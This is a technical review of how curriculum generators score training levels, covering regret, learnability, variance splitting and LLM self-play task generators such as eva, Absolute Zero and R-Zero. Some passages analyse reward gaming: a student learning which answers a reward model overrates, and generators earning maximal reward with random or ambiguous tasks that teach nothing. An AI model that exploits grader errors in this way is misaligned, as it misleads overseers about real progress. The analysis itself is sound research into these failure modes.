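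Experiments on mixing random levels into training have measured general performance, with differing results. Monette and colleagues write that level-selection methods tend to work best when training includes some unfiltered random levels. Rutherford and colleagues varied the share of selected levels in a method that selects by learnability. In mazes, a half-random batch did slightly better than a fully selected one, but in robot navigation a higher selected share did better. In Procgen, Garcin and colleagues mixed uniform sampling into selection by value loss. The test return fell from 130 to 125, a difference within the variation between runs, while the classifier's accuracy rose from 35% to 39%. None of these experiments checked whether mixing corrected a decision that depends on hidden odds.

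Recent systems continue this practice. *DeliveryGym* (2026), an environment for training agents to plan deliveries in a simulated city, aims 70% of training groups at the agent's current weaknesses and draws the other 30% from the base distribution. With the ice rates above, 29.5% of roads would have ice under that split.

Mixing should also make training steadier, because changes in the generator's choices affect only part of the batch. Obando-Ceron and colleagues note that such changes add to the instability that the student's changing behaviour already causes.

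### Required knowledge and rare cases

The corrections differ in what a designer has to know about deployment.

| Correction | Knowledge of the true distribution | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Naive grounding | exact odds of the hidden facts | a way to redraw those facts |
| SAMPLR | exact odds, updated from the history | a simulator that can start from any state |
| DRED | a few hundred sample levels | the levels' parameters and a simulator that accepts new ones |
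| ProCuRL-Target | a sample of target tasks | a distance between tasks and the highest possible return |
| Mixing | a supply of real levels | none |

A sample is easier to obtain than exact odds, but it only estimates them. If 5% of roads are icy, a sample of 100 has at least seven icy roads about 23% of the time. Seven is enough to wrongly make slow driving look better. With a sample of 512 roads, this mistake happens only about 4% of the time.

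Rare cases need much larger samples. A hazard that occurs on 1 level in 1,000 is missing from 60% of samples of 512 levels and from 90% of samples of 100. If an unprepared student loses 1,000 whenever it meets the hazard, it loses an average of 1 per episode, but the hazard may be missing from both the training levels and a test set of similar size.

A generative model cannot reliably fill this gap. DRED's students did well on the unusual mazes, but those mazes contained familiar tiles in new proportions, and the moss was still near the goal. If no sample level contains ice, the autoencoder has no examples from which to learn what an icy road looks like or how often one occurs. Random edits could add ice if the simulator allows it, but its frequency would be arbitrary.

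Restricting the generator to a sample therefore gives up some of the benefit of searching for regret. In the cheese mazes, ACCEL found useful levels that made up only 1 in 100,000 random draws, and a sample of 512 would almost certainly have contained none. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes RACGEN, which searches for rare failures by concentrating on low-return tasks in distributions with many extreme cases. This kind of search needs a distribution that can produce the rare tasks. A designer who knows about a missing hazard can add it by hand, but then has to estimate its odds, as with SAMPLR.

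## Scores meant to separate noise from learnable error (from 2024)

Training on levels from the true distribution corrects the odds, but the generator must still choose which of those levels the student practises. Since 2024, several research groups have replaced estimated regret with scores that should be high only where the student can improve. A widely used one is learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on a level. Rutherford and colleagues chose it after checking what the older scores measure.

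### What the older scores follow

Their main test is JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot must cross an 11-by-11-metre map without hitting anything. The robot receives laser readings with a range of 6 metres, its own speed and the direction of the goal. It gets a reward of 4 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 4 for a collision, with small rewards and penalties along the way.

The researchers let a student trained with PLR and MaxMC play random levels and collected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bins of success rate between 0 and 1. They then ran the student on each level again in ten parallel copies and compared each level's scores with its success rate and learnability.

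A good estimate of regret should fall as the success rate rises, because regret is roughly 1 minus the success rate when the level is solvable and success earns 1. MaxMC instead rose slightly with the success rate, and it did not correlate with learnability. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that it also gave high priority to levels the student had already solved.

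The levels in the generators' buffers are consistent with this finding. The table gives averages over training for three runs. Its last two rows come from Rutherford and colleagues' own method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL).

| Levels | Mean learnability | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.01 | 96% |
| PLR, MaxMC | 0.02 | 98% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 95% |
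| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.01 | 100% |
| SFL, all random draws | 0.01 | 99% |
| SFL, selected levels | 0.22 | 61% |

By this measure, the regret-based methods stored levels that were hardly more useful than random ones.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor value estimates are the cause, because the robot sees too little of the map to judge how well it will do. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each level consists of one decision, all levels look alike, and success gives a reward of 1. If the student solves 70% of levels overall, it forecasts 0.7 on every level. Positive value loss then averages 0.3p, where p is the student's success rate on the level, so it is highest on levels the student always solves. MaxMC is 0.3 on every level the student has ever solved, including those it has mastered.

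In this example, the forecast of 0.7 is the correct average over levels that the student cannot tell apart, so a better-trained value network would not improve the scores.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks. In its most complex setting, PLR kept replaying levels with a high positive value loss, although the student rarely solved them and their learnability was low. The value network also became worse at ranking outcomes during training. Limiting the size of the network's weights and changing how it predicts values kept its rankings more accurate and raised solve rates, even though the rule for selecting levels stayed the same. The experiment does not establish whether the student could have improved on the replayed levels or whether their regret was irreducible.

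### Sampling for Learnability

SFL estimates the success rate by playing. With its default settings, it repeats these steps:

1. Draw 5,000 random levels and run the current student on each for 2,000 time steps, without updating it.
2. Compute each level's success rate p and store the 1,000 levels with the highest p(1 − p).
3. Train the student for 50 rounds on batches that are half stored levels and half new random ones.

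For JaxNav, the researchers stored only 100 levels and trained only on those. They multiply p by 1 − p to get the score, reasoning that a student needs both some successes to learn from, which p measures, and some room for improvement, which 1 − p measures.

They also tested the students on 10,000 random solvable levels instead of a few hand-built mazes, running each student ten times on every level. They then reran each student on the levels where it had done worst and reported only the second result. This avoids counting levels that looked hard only because of bad luck in the first ten episodes.

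On JaxNav with one robot, all methods had similar average success, but SFL's students did better on their worst levels. SFL also beat the older methods on JaxNav with four robots and in XLand-Minigrid, a set of grid tasks with varying rules. In ordinary mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-built tests, but SFL did best on the worst cases.

Exact regret was the only score that matched SFL on both JaxNav tests with one robot. The researchers scored levels by 1 − p and restricted the generator to solvable ones. Without that restriction, the score worked badly because an unsolvable level gets a score of 1 although its true regret is 0. The results therefore count against the estimates of regret more than against regret itself. They agree with the maze experiments by Monette and colleagues, where exact regret gave the best worst-case results.

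A cruder version of SFL gave the same score to every level with a success rate p strictly between 0 and 1. It did worse than scoring levels by p(1 − p) but still beat the older methods on JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, so much of the benefit may come from leaving out levels that the student always or never solves.

Later papers have adopted the method. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability because of the correlation study. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) calls SFL the best approach on Kinetix and improves it further by running over a million copies of the environment at once.

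### The coin gets the highest score

A student wins on the coin level half the time, whatever it does, so the level's learnability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest possible score. The button level, where the student has something to learn, scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

Positive value loss gives the same averages on one-decision levels when the forecasts are perfect. SFL therefore removes the errors caused by bad forecasts but not the error caused by chance. If 2% of random draws were coin levels, a sample of 5,000 would contain about 100 of them, enough to fill the JaxNav buffer.

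Short trials add a different error. If the student succeeds on a level 95% of the time, it has a 1.4% chance of winning exactly two of four episodes. Among 5,000 such levels, about 68 would get the top score by luck. More episodes would remove those levels from the buffer, but the coin levels would stay.

Rutherford and colleagues restrict SFL to deterministic environments where the student either succeeds or fails. For other kinds of reward, they suggest using the variance of the return over repeated plays, since p(1 − p) is the variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

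Monette and colleagues turned this suggestion into a score, but found that levels where the student does very badly can also have a high variance. They therefore favour levels whose average return is close to that of the buffer:

Score = σ_level · N(μ_level | μ, σ²).

Here μ_level and σ_level are the mean and standard deviation of the returns on the level. N is the density of a normal distribution whose μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the level averages in the buffer. On Craftax, a survival game, methods that used this score did better than PLR with MaxMC.

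They present the score as a generalisation to deterministic environments, but when outcomes depend on chance, it can do worse than plain learnability. In a buffer where μ is 0.5 and σ is 0.2, the coin level has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean exactly at the average. The button level has a standard deviation of 0.3, and its mean of 0.1 is far below the average, which cuts its score by a further factor of 7. The coin level therefore scores about 12 times as high as the button level, compared with 2.8 times under p(1 − p).

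### Splitting the variance

Learnability treats all variation in the return as a sign of something to learn. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, separates variation due to chance from variation due to the student's choices. For a level with one decision, it gives

Var(R) = E over a of [ Var(R | a) ] + Var over a of [ E(R | a) ],

where R is the return and a is the action, drawn from the student's policy. The first term is the variance that remains once the action is fixed. The second measures how much the expected return differs between the actions the student takes.

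The table applies this formula to the examples used so far, with rewards of 1 and 0. The figures are new calculations.

| Level | Learnability | From chance | From the choice of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin level | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Deterministic level, solved half the time | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Lottery that pays in 10% of episodes | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Button level | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| T-maze, goal fixed, student guesses | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
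| T-maze, goal redrawn with equal odds | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The button level ranks above both the coin level and the lottery in the last column. Returns and forecasts alone could not distinguish the lottery from the button level, but this split also uses the action.

A program can measure the last column by letting the student choose an action, playing it twice from the same starting state with a new random seed each time, and repeating this for many choices. The two returns in each pair are equal if the action determines the result and unrelated if a coin does. The covariance between the first and second returns is an unbiased estimate of the variance due to the action, so it averages 0 on the coin level and 0.25 on the deterministic one.

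The seeds must be new, because a stored seed would make a lucky guess look like a skill.

The program also has to redraw hidden facts between plays, using their true odds. Otherwise, in a T-maze, the goal stays fixed and the choice of arm accounts for all the variance, even though the student cannot know which arm is right. With redrawing, if the goal is on the left in 80% of mazes, the last column becomes 0.09 for a guessing student, because the student can still learn to prefer the left.

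### What the test costs

The estimate is noisy when it uses few pairs. On the coin level, ten pairs give a standard error of about 0.08, so a coin level could easily score as high as the button level. With 100 pairs the standard error falls to 0.025, but that takes 200 plays. Even then, the highest score among 5,000 coin levels would be around 0.09, the button level's true value. A generator should therefore retest its chosen levels, as Rutherford and colleagues do when they evaluate students.

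Fast simulators make extra plays practical. With the published settings for one robot, SFL uses 10 million steps to score levels for every 6.6 million steps of training. It still took only 10% longer than domain randomisation (46 minutes against 42), because the scoring episodes run in parallel and need no updates. On a slow simulator or a real robot, that many steps could make the method impractical.

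Long episodes take much more computation to test. The program has to repeat single decisions and let the student continue normally from each. It can't repeat a whole list of actions, because the right action after one coin flip may be wrong after another. In a 50-step episode, testing ten choices twice at every step means running 1,000 continuations that average about 25 steps each, or about 25,000 steps in total.

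Like learnability, the test also misses regret when the student always makes the same wrong choice. The student's returns then do not vary with its actions, so the level scores 0 however large the regret is.

### The falling cube

*DemoStart* (Bauza, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case of a score that counted luck as something to learn. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a simulated robot arm with a three-fingered hand, rewarding it only when it completed a task. Many episodes began partway through a human demonstration to make the first successes easier.

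Their generator chose these starting states with a rule called *zero-variance filtering*. The student played four episodes from a state. If it succeeded in some and failed in others, it played 50 more from the same state and learned from them. Otherwise the generator tried another state. This rule turns learnability into a yes-or-no test. A state where the student succeeds 98% of the time passes only 8% of the time, while a state where a fair coin flip decides success passes 87.5% of the time.

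In one task, the robot had to turn a cube until a given side faced up. One demonstration included lifting the cube and dropping it. When an episode began just before the drop, the result was as unpredictable as a die roll, so this state kept passing the filter even late in training. If the landing alone decided the outcome and each side were equally likely, the state would pass the filter about 52% of the time.

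The team replaced the demonstration with one in which the hand held the cube firmly throughout. They also changed the order in which the generator tested states, so that it began with the task's normal starting state, then worked through the demonstration from beginning to end, and used the first state that passed. Once the student could sometimes succeed from early states, it no longer practised from later ones such as the drop. Bauza and colleagues report that this made training faster and more stable, and improved the final result.

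The simulator in this case was deterministic, and tiny differences in the robot's movements decided how the cube landed. Repeating the same action with new random seeds would give the same landing every time, so the variance split would wrongly classify the drop as learnable. Some precise release does land the cube correctly, but the student cannot control its fingers that finely.

A better test would add a small random disturbance to each repeated action, about as large as the normal variation in the student's movements. Any difference in results would then be attributed to chance. The training setup included random forces and varied physics, but not in episodes that began from a demonstration.

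The team could remove the bad demonstration by hand because the task had only a few demonstrations. A generator that builds thousands of levels needs to find such cases automatically.

### Estimating uncertainty with several networks

Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, estimate noise without repeating actions. Their method, UPER, chooses which stored transitions an agent should learn from again. Each transition records one step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The usual rule picks transitions with large temporal-difference errors, so it keeps returning to transitions with random rewards.

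UPER trains ten predictors that share most of one network. Each starts from different weights and learns from a different random half of the data. Each predicts a whole distribution of returns for an action, in the form of quantiles, which are values that divide the distribution into equal shares. If θ is a predicted quantile and Y is the return that the transition suggests, the method computes:

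- Aleatoric uncertainty: A = the variance across quantiles, after averaging each quantile over the ten predictors.
- Disagreement: D = the variance of each quantile across the ten predictors, averaged over the quantiles.
- Epistemic uncertainty: E = D + (Y − mean of all θ)².

The squared term covers the case where all ten predictors agree on the wrong value. The sum of E and A is the average squared distance between Y and the predicted quantiles.

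The priority of a transition is

Priority = ½ ln(1 + E/A).

This formula is the *information gain* from one noisy observation of an unknown mean. Suppose the uncertainty about the mean has variance E, and each observation adds noise of variance A. One observation reduces the variance of the uncertainty to EA/(E + A). For normal distributions, entropy, a measure of uncertainty, then drops by ½ ln(1 + E/A). If two means are equally uncertain, it is better to sample the one with less noisy observations, because each observation reveals more.

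On the coin level, once the predictors have learned the odds perfectly, D is 0 and A is 0.25. But Y is still 1 or 0, always 0.5 away from the average prediction, so E is also 0.25 and the priority is ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. Using the observed result therefore adds some noise to what should be a measure of ignorance.

The priority is still much better than the error it replaces. Suppose an action always pays 1, but the predictors value it at 0.5, with a spread A of 0.01. Its temporal-difference error is 0.5, the same as the coin's, but UPER gives it a priority of 1.63, almost five times the coin's. If the coin paid 100 or 0, its error would grow a hundredfold, but its priority would remain 0.35.

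### Results in toy tasks and Atari games

The first experiment has five gambles with the same average reward of 2, but the standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 2.1 across them. When the agent chose samples by error, it sampled the noisy gambles too often and learned the averages more slowly. UPER did almost as well as an ideal rule that used the true distance between each estimate and the correct average. Choosing the least-sampled gamble gave results in between, because that rule doesn't account for noisy gambles taking longer to learn.

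The second experiment uses a small grid with random rewards near the start and a larger, certain reward at the end. Replay prioritized by error concentrated on the random rewards, while UPER spent more time on the later steps and learned faster. The experiment estimated epistemic uncertainty from the number of visits to each state, so it tests the priority formula but not the ten predictors.

The full method was then tested on 57 Atari games, with three runs per game. UPER had a higher median score than every alternative throughout training. The most informative comparison was with an alternative that used the same ten predictors but chose transitions by error, so only the priority differed. UPER improved most in games such as *Asterix* and *Chopper Command*. It did worse in others, including *Breakout*, but by smaller margins.

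Whether noise explains the improvement is less clear, because the Atari comparison does not vary the amount of randomness. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that Atari games were originally deterministic and that researchers later added randomness by making actions repeat unexpectedly. The formula could also help for other reasons, for instance by favouring transitions on which the predictors disagree because they have seen few similar ones.

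*Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that methods of this kind often need extra computation because they use several networks or several passes through one. Sharing most of the network reduces the extra computation. In a timing test on the game *Pong*, using ten predictors instead of one took 12% longer on a graphics processor and 60% longer on an ordinary processor.

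### From transitions to levels

UPER ranks single steps, while a generator has to rank whole levels. Its most useful idea for a generator is to predict a separate distribution of returns for each action. On the button level, pressing green always returns 1, so the predictors can learn that this action has no noise. On the lottery, every action has the same wide spread of returns. The predictors could learn this difference between the levels, which the variance split measures with repeated plays.

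This approach also handles hidden facts differently than regret does. In a T-maze, the predictors do not know where the goal is, so they learn that either arm may win or lose. Once they agree on the odds, their disagreement, D, falls to 0, although the regret on each maze is still 1. A generator that ranked levels by disagreement would therefore eventually move on to ordinary mazes, whereas regret stagnation keeps a regret-based generator from doing so. But the predictors learn the odds that occur in training, so the approach would still need grounding.

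Several changes would be necessary:

- A level's score should leave out the squared term or average Y over many visits. Otherwise, a level with many coin flips would keep a priority of about 0.35 per step, more than a level the student has mastered.
- Many of the students in this literature learn one value per state, so they would need an additional network that predicts returns for each action.
- The predictors would have to judge new levels from levels they have already seen, and they might all be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar one.

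### Measuring progress instead of error

Another approach is to score what the student learns. It comes from research on curiosity, where an agent earns a bonus for visiting places it cannot yet predict. The agent can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because it can never predict the next frame. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) therefore rewards learning progress instead of surprise. The agent makes no progress on static, so it should earn no bonus for watching it.

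The student's true progress on the coin level is also zero, but measuring it accurately takes many episodes. The average return over ten episodes before an update differs from the average over ten after it by about 0.18 on average, through luck alone. With 100 episodes each, the difference falls to about 0.06. Unlike learnability, measured progress approaches the correct value of 0 as the number of episodes grows.

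Yuan and colleagues object that in highly random environments, noise from replaying a level can hide the real improvement. They avoid this problem by measuring how far an update moves the student's weights. But random rewards also move the weights, and an experiment from 2026 suggests that this effect matters.

In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) trained an image classifier and let an agent choose which of four groups of images to train it on. In one group the labels were always correct. In the other three, the program drew a new label at random each time, so 50%, 67% or 75% of the labels were noise, depending on the group. They measured the classifier's total loss over training and compared it with the loss under uniform sampling, averaging over 20 runs.

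When the agent chose images by prediction error, it concentrated on the noisiest group and the loss was 23% higher. Choosing by the size of the gradient, which is closely related to the size of a weight change, raised it by 7%. Their own score caused no increase:

Score = (1/√d) · Σᵢ |gᵢ · mᵢ / sᵢ|.

For each of the d weights, gᵢ is the change computed from the new example, mᵢ is a running average of the changes computed from earlier examples, and sᵢ adjusts for scale. Noise pushes the weights in different directions and cancels out in the running average, while a learnable pattern keeps pushing them the same way.

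The score led to nearly uniform sampling across the four groups, so it avoided the harm but did not improve on random choice. It helped, however, when an agent had to explore a chain of rooms that it could see only partly. An agent rewarded for prediction error spent much of its time turning on the spot, because each turn brought something unpredictable into view. With six rooms, the prediction-error bonus was hardly better than no bonus, but agents that used the new score still solved the task.

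This is the closest recent test of a score under controlled noise, but it uses single examples instead of levels. As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to vary the amount of randomness in whole levels and compare how generators rank them.

The method might handle T-mazes well, because the opposing updates from left and right goals would cancel out in the running average as long as the generator kept mixing the two. If it offered only one kind for a while, the average would begin to reflect that kind's updates, and those mazes would score highly again. Blad and colleagues also warn against computing the score from the student's own policy, because the score would then depend on the updates it causes. They use a separate network that predicts observations, but a score based on that network could miss a level where the student can predict what will happen and still chooses badly.

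## Chance in tasks written by language models (from 2024)

Since 2024, researchers have also used large language models, which are neural networks that produce text, as generators. These models can write mathematics questions, programming exercises or the code of a game. The student is often a language model too, sometimes the same one. Researchers call the generator a creator, proposer or challenger, and the student a solver.

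Most of these systems favour tasks on which the student's results vary, so chance can mislead them as it misleads learnability. It can enter in three ways:

- A question may have no single right answer. "How many whole numbers are there between 1 and 10?" has the answer 8 or 10, depending on whether the ends count.
- A grader may be unreliable. Many tasks have no answer key, so a separate network called a reward model scores the answers, and it makes mistakes.
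- A program may give a different output each time it runs, so a question about its output has no fixed answer.

The student adds its own randomness, because a language model usually draws each word at random from probabilities it has computed. If the student gets a sum right in half its attempts, training can raise that share to 100%. A generator should look for this kind of variation, but it cannot distinguish it from the other three kinds by counting right and wrong answers.

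### Regret from graded answers

Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, apply minimax regret to a language model's prompts, which are the requests it has to answer. Their method is called eva, short for Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play. In asymmetric self-play, one player sets tasks and the other solves them. Nobody knows the best possible answer to a prompt x, so eva compares the student's own answers yᵢ, using the reward model's scores r:

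Score(x) = max over i of r(x, yᵢ) − min over i of r(x, yᵢ).

In the version that updates its prompts continually during training, the average score replaces the minimum. Otherwise, each round works as follows:

1. The student writes six answers to each of 10,000 prompts, and the reward model scores them.
2. The program draws a quarter of the prompts, favouring those with a large gap between the best and worst answers.
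3. A language model rewrites the chosen prompts, for example by adding a constraint or a reasoning step.
4. The program builds a new training set from 80% rewritten and 20% original prompts.
5. The student answers these prompts and learns to prefer its best-scored answer to its worst-scored one.

Suppose the student writes four equally good poems, and the reward model's scores differ only by normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of s. On average, the highest score is 1.03s too high and the lowest is 1.03s too low. The expected gap between them is about 2.06s, even though the student has nothing to learn. With six poems the gap is 2.53s, because extra samples increase the bias, as they do in PAIRED.

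A sum that the student gets right half the time, scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, has an expected gap of 0.97 across six answers. The poem prompt therefore scores higher than the sum whenever s is above 0.38. If 10% of prompts were like the poem with s = 1 and the rest were like the sum, step 2 would raise the share of poem prompts to about 20%. In step 5, the student would then learn to prefer one poem over another for no good reason.

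Grading errors are a larger problem when some prompts are harder to grade than others. Errors of equal size on every prompt would mostly blur the ranking. Ye and colleagues treat the reward model as a fixed and perfect judge, but they acknowledge that eva can produce prompts unlike those the reward model has seen, so the reward model may need further training.

A fixed reward model also gives the same poem the same score every time, so its error is like a die roll with a stored seed. The student can learn which poems the model overrates. Scoring each poem twice with the same model would not reveal the error, but a second reward model with independent errors could, because the two models' scores on the poem prompt would be uncorrelated on average.

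On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, eva raised the student's win rate from 51.6% to 60.1% in one round. Rewriting randomly chosen prompts raised it to 57.5%, so choosing prompts by eva's score accounted for less than a third of the gain. Choosing prompts by the variance of their scores raised it to only 54.8%.

Ye and colleagues explain this last result by a weak correlation between the variance and the gap. That is surprising, because for any six numbers the standard deviation is between 0.29 and 0.5 times the gap. A simpler explanation is that variance grows with the square of the gap, so choosing by variance favors the prompts with the largest gaps more strongly. If many of those gaps come from grading errors, this would make the selection worse.

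Better reward models also led to better students. For example, replacing a reward model of 0.4 billion parameters with one of 8 billion raised the win rate from 58.9% to 60.2%. This comparison does not isolate the effect on the choice of prompts, because the reward model also determines which answers the student learns to prefer.

### Programs that must give the same output twice

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids reward models by using tasks that a computer can check. One language model acts as both generator and student. As generator, it writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. As student, it sees two of these three parts and must work out the third. When the missing part is the program, it sees several input-output pairs and a short description.

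If the student's success rate on a task is p, the generator's reward is 1 − p, or zero if the student never succeeds. For solvable tasks with a fixed answer, this reward equals the student's regret, except on tasks the student never solves.

Without further checks, a random program would earn a high reward. Suppose a program returns a random whole number from 1 to 4. The computer stores the output of one run as the right answer, and the student guesses it a quarter of the time. With n attempts per task, the generator's expected reward is

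(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With eight attempts and p = ¼, this is 0.65, the most that any success rate can give.

Zhao and colleagues run each program twice and reject it if the outputs differ. They do this to keep answers easy to check, not to protect the curriculum, and they hope to include random programs in future versions.

Running each program twice catches only some random programs. A program that flips a fair coin passes this check half the time, and one that picks randomly from four numbers passes a quarter of the time. But the generator receives a penalty of 1 for each rejected program, so its average reward is −0.25 for the coin program and −0.59 for the four-number program. The check can therefore still teach the generator to avoid such programs. Running each program ten times would reduce the coin program's chance of passing to 0.2%.

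The check cannot detect a program that computes a pseudo-random number from a fixed seed, because the program's output never changes. Whether such a task counts as chance depends on the student's abilities, since a student that can do the arithmetic could learn to find the answer, while one that can't has to guess.

The check doesn't remove ambiguity either. Suppose the student has to write a program and sees only that the input 0 gives 0 and the input 2 gives 4. Both doubling and squaring fit these examples, but only squaring fits the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues place no restrictions on the description, so it may not resolve the ambiguity. If the student guesses between the two, the generator earns about 0.5, although no amount of skill would help the student.

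*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues more broadly against such games, on the grounds that a sufficiently capable generator has strategies that earn the highest reward while the student learns nothing useful, and that one of these also works in *Absolute Zero*. The argument starts from the generator's real goal, which is to produce a particular success rate. Chance would be an easy way to do that, since a program that picks at random from four numbers gives a guessing student a 25% success rate.

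### Rewarding split answers

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, have no outside check on the answers. A generator writes a mathematics question, the student answers it ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label, the answer that training treats as correct. If p̂ is the share of the ten answers that match the label, the generator earns

Reward = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|,

minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the batch. The student then trains on questions where between three and seven of its ten answers match the label.

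Huang and colleagues justify the peak at ½ with a result from earlier work, that the distance between the student's policy and the best one is at least p̂(1 − p̂) divided by a constant. The expression p̂(1 − p̂) is the formula for learnability, except that p̂ here measures how often the student agrees with itself rather than how often it is right.

If the student answers the question about numbers between 1 and 10 with 8 half the time and 10 half the time, the expected reward is 0.75 before the penalty, and the question has an 89% chance of passing the filter. A clear question that the student gets right half the time, with the mistakes spread over many different answers, has almost exactly the same expected reward and chance of passing.

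Splitting the variance by action would not reveal the ambiguity, because the label stays fixed during training. The answer 8 always earns the same reward, so the student can learn which reading the vote happened to favour. Repeating the vote with ten new answers would help, because the label would change about half the time for the ambiguous question and almost never for the clear one. However, a clear question with one very common mistake would also fail this test.

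R-Zero improved students at first. The average score of a model with 4 billion parameters on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. R-Zero's labels became less accurate over the same period. Their accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and then 63% over the first three rounds when GPT-4o was the judge, and from 71% to 42% over four rounds when Gemini judged another sample of questions.

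Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline. Their smallest model began to get worse while 71% of its labels were still correct, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until label accuracy had fallen to 49%. The decline therefore doesn't start at the same accuracy in every model, but wrong labels could still be the main cause if smaller models tolerate fewer errors.

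They also argue that the filter removes ambiguous questions, because these often produce low agreement. Training without the filter lowered the average mathematics score from 49.1 to 47.4. But low agreement is typical only of questions with many possible answers, so a question with two readings usually passes.

### Measured growth in invalid questions

The later study *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with R-Zero, found that the filter makes this problem worse. The study repeated R-Zero's training and used GPT-5.6-Sol to judge 200 generated questions from each round. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed the filter were valid.

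The study also sorted 1,317 invalid questions from the first five rounds by their main fault:

| Fault | Share |
|---|---|
| Contradictory conditions | 28.9% |
| No solution | 27.5% |
| Ambiguous | 23.9% |
| Missing information | 13.7% |
| Badly formed or other | 6.0% |

Most of these questions have no single right answer, although fewer than a quarter are ambiguous in the strict sense. The breakdown combines all five rounds, so it does not show whether ambiguity became more common.

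To test whether invalid questions do harm, the researchers trained the same model on two sets of 1,273 questions. The sets shared 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired by GPT-5.6-Sol in the other. The model trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.5 for the other.

R-Quest first trains the student to answer "invalid" when a question is faulty. The generator loses reward if more than half of nine responses are "invalid". R-Quest also penalises questions that repeat the same exercise in different words. With these changes, between 94.5% and 97.5% of questions were valid in rounds four to ten. After ten rounds, R-Quest's student averaged 51.9 on the benchmarks, while R-Zero's had fallen from 46.2 to 34.6.

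These results show that invalid questions became common when the generator was rewarded for splitting the student's answers, that the filter favoured them in the fifth round, and that training on them did harm. The original reward probably contributed to the problem, because a different reward kept nearly all questions valid. But the study does not test whether the generator moved towards invalid questions because they split the student's answers. It might also have become worse at writing mathematics. R-Zero's share of valid questions had recovered to 49% by round ten, which does not fit a steady drift towards ambiguity.

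Invalid questions don't fully explain the collapse either. Even on valid questions, only 2% of R-Zero's labels were correct in round ten, compared with 55% of R-Quest's. R-Zero's questions had also become repetitive, with the five most common types making up 69% of its training data by round five.

When R-Quest's student checked held-out questions in round ten, it rejected 86% of the invalid ones, but the published accuracy implies that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. GPT-5.6-Sol supplied both the examples from which the student learned to judge validity and the verdicts on R-Quest's questions, so any mistakes GPT-5.6-Sol makes consistently would not show up in the results.

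*Tempo-Zero* (2026) measures errors in majority votes more directly. Its questions are about videos, and programs compute the correct answers. A vote among eight answers would have given the wrong label for 57% of questions with a 4-billion-parameter model and 48% with an 8-billion-parameter one. For the smaller model, all eight answers agreed on a wrong label in 21% of cases. A reward for split answers would miss these cases, because the student is consistently wrong.

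Other researchers have begun to change R-Zero's reward. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) objects that the reward measures only how confused the student is, not whether a question would teach the student to use tools. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the student differ in their most common answer. Ambiguous questions could still score highly. If every version answers 8 half the time and 10 the other half, luck decides which answer is more common for each version, so any two versions would disagree about half the time.

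These studies measure faulty questions and wrong labels, but not whether generators favour tasks with noisy grades, so the poem example remains an inference from eva's formula.

### Writing the code of a game

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses a language model to write levels as programs. Its method, DiCode, trains a student to play the survival game Craftax. Each program sets a goal, such as defeating a certain creature, and can change the map, the student's starting equipment and the rules of combat.

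The game world is stochastic. Each program describes a distribution of starting states, so the student gets a new layout in every episode. The formal definition also allows random events during play.

Because the layout changes in every episode, a lucky layout does not add regret the way a stored seed would. But DiCode selects levels by learnability, which this luck can still raise. If a program places a necessary resource within reach in only half of its layouts, even a perfect player succeeds only half the time, and the level keeps the highest possible learnability score.

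DiCode also uses learnability to choose which level the language model modifies next. A level qualifies only if the student succeeds on it at least half the time and has a success rate below 25% on every existing variation. A level decided by luck therefore stops qualifying once the student's success rate on one variation reaches 25%, but the student may keep replaying it.

The student spends 20% of its training steps in the original game, partly to limit the shift between training and the target. This may not be enough to correct false odds. In the earlier example of batches that mix real and generated roads, 20% real roads is too few, because a driver who saw no frost would still put the chance of ice at 9.9%, above the 6.7% at which driving slowly becomes better.

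DiCode's student has an advantage over that driver because it receives a code for the current level's goal. If the code also distinguishes the original game from the generated levels, the student could learn separate odds for each. DiCode's mean return was 17% higher than that of the strongest alternative, but we can't tell from this result whether the student learned the right odds.

### Different meanings of "grounded"

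Papers on language models often call a method grounded if something outside the model determines the right answers. In environment design, grounding means matching how often each situation occurs at deployment, so a method can be grounded in one sense but not the other.

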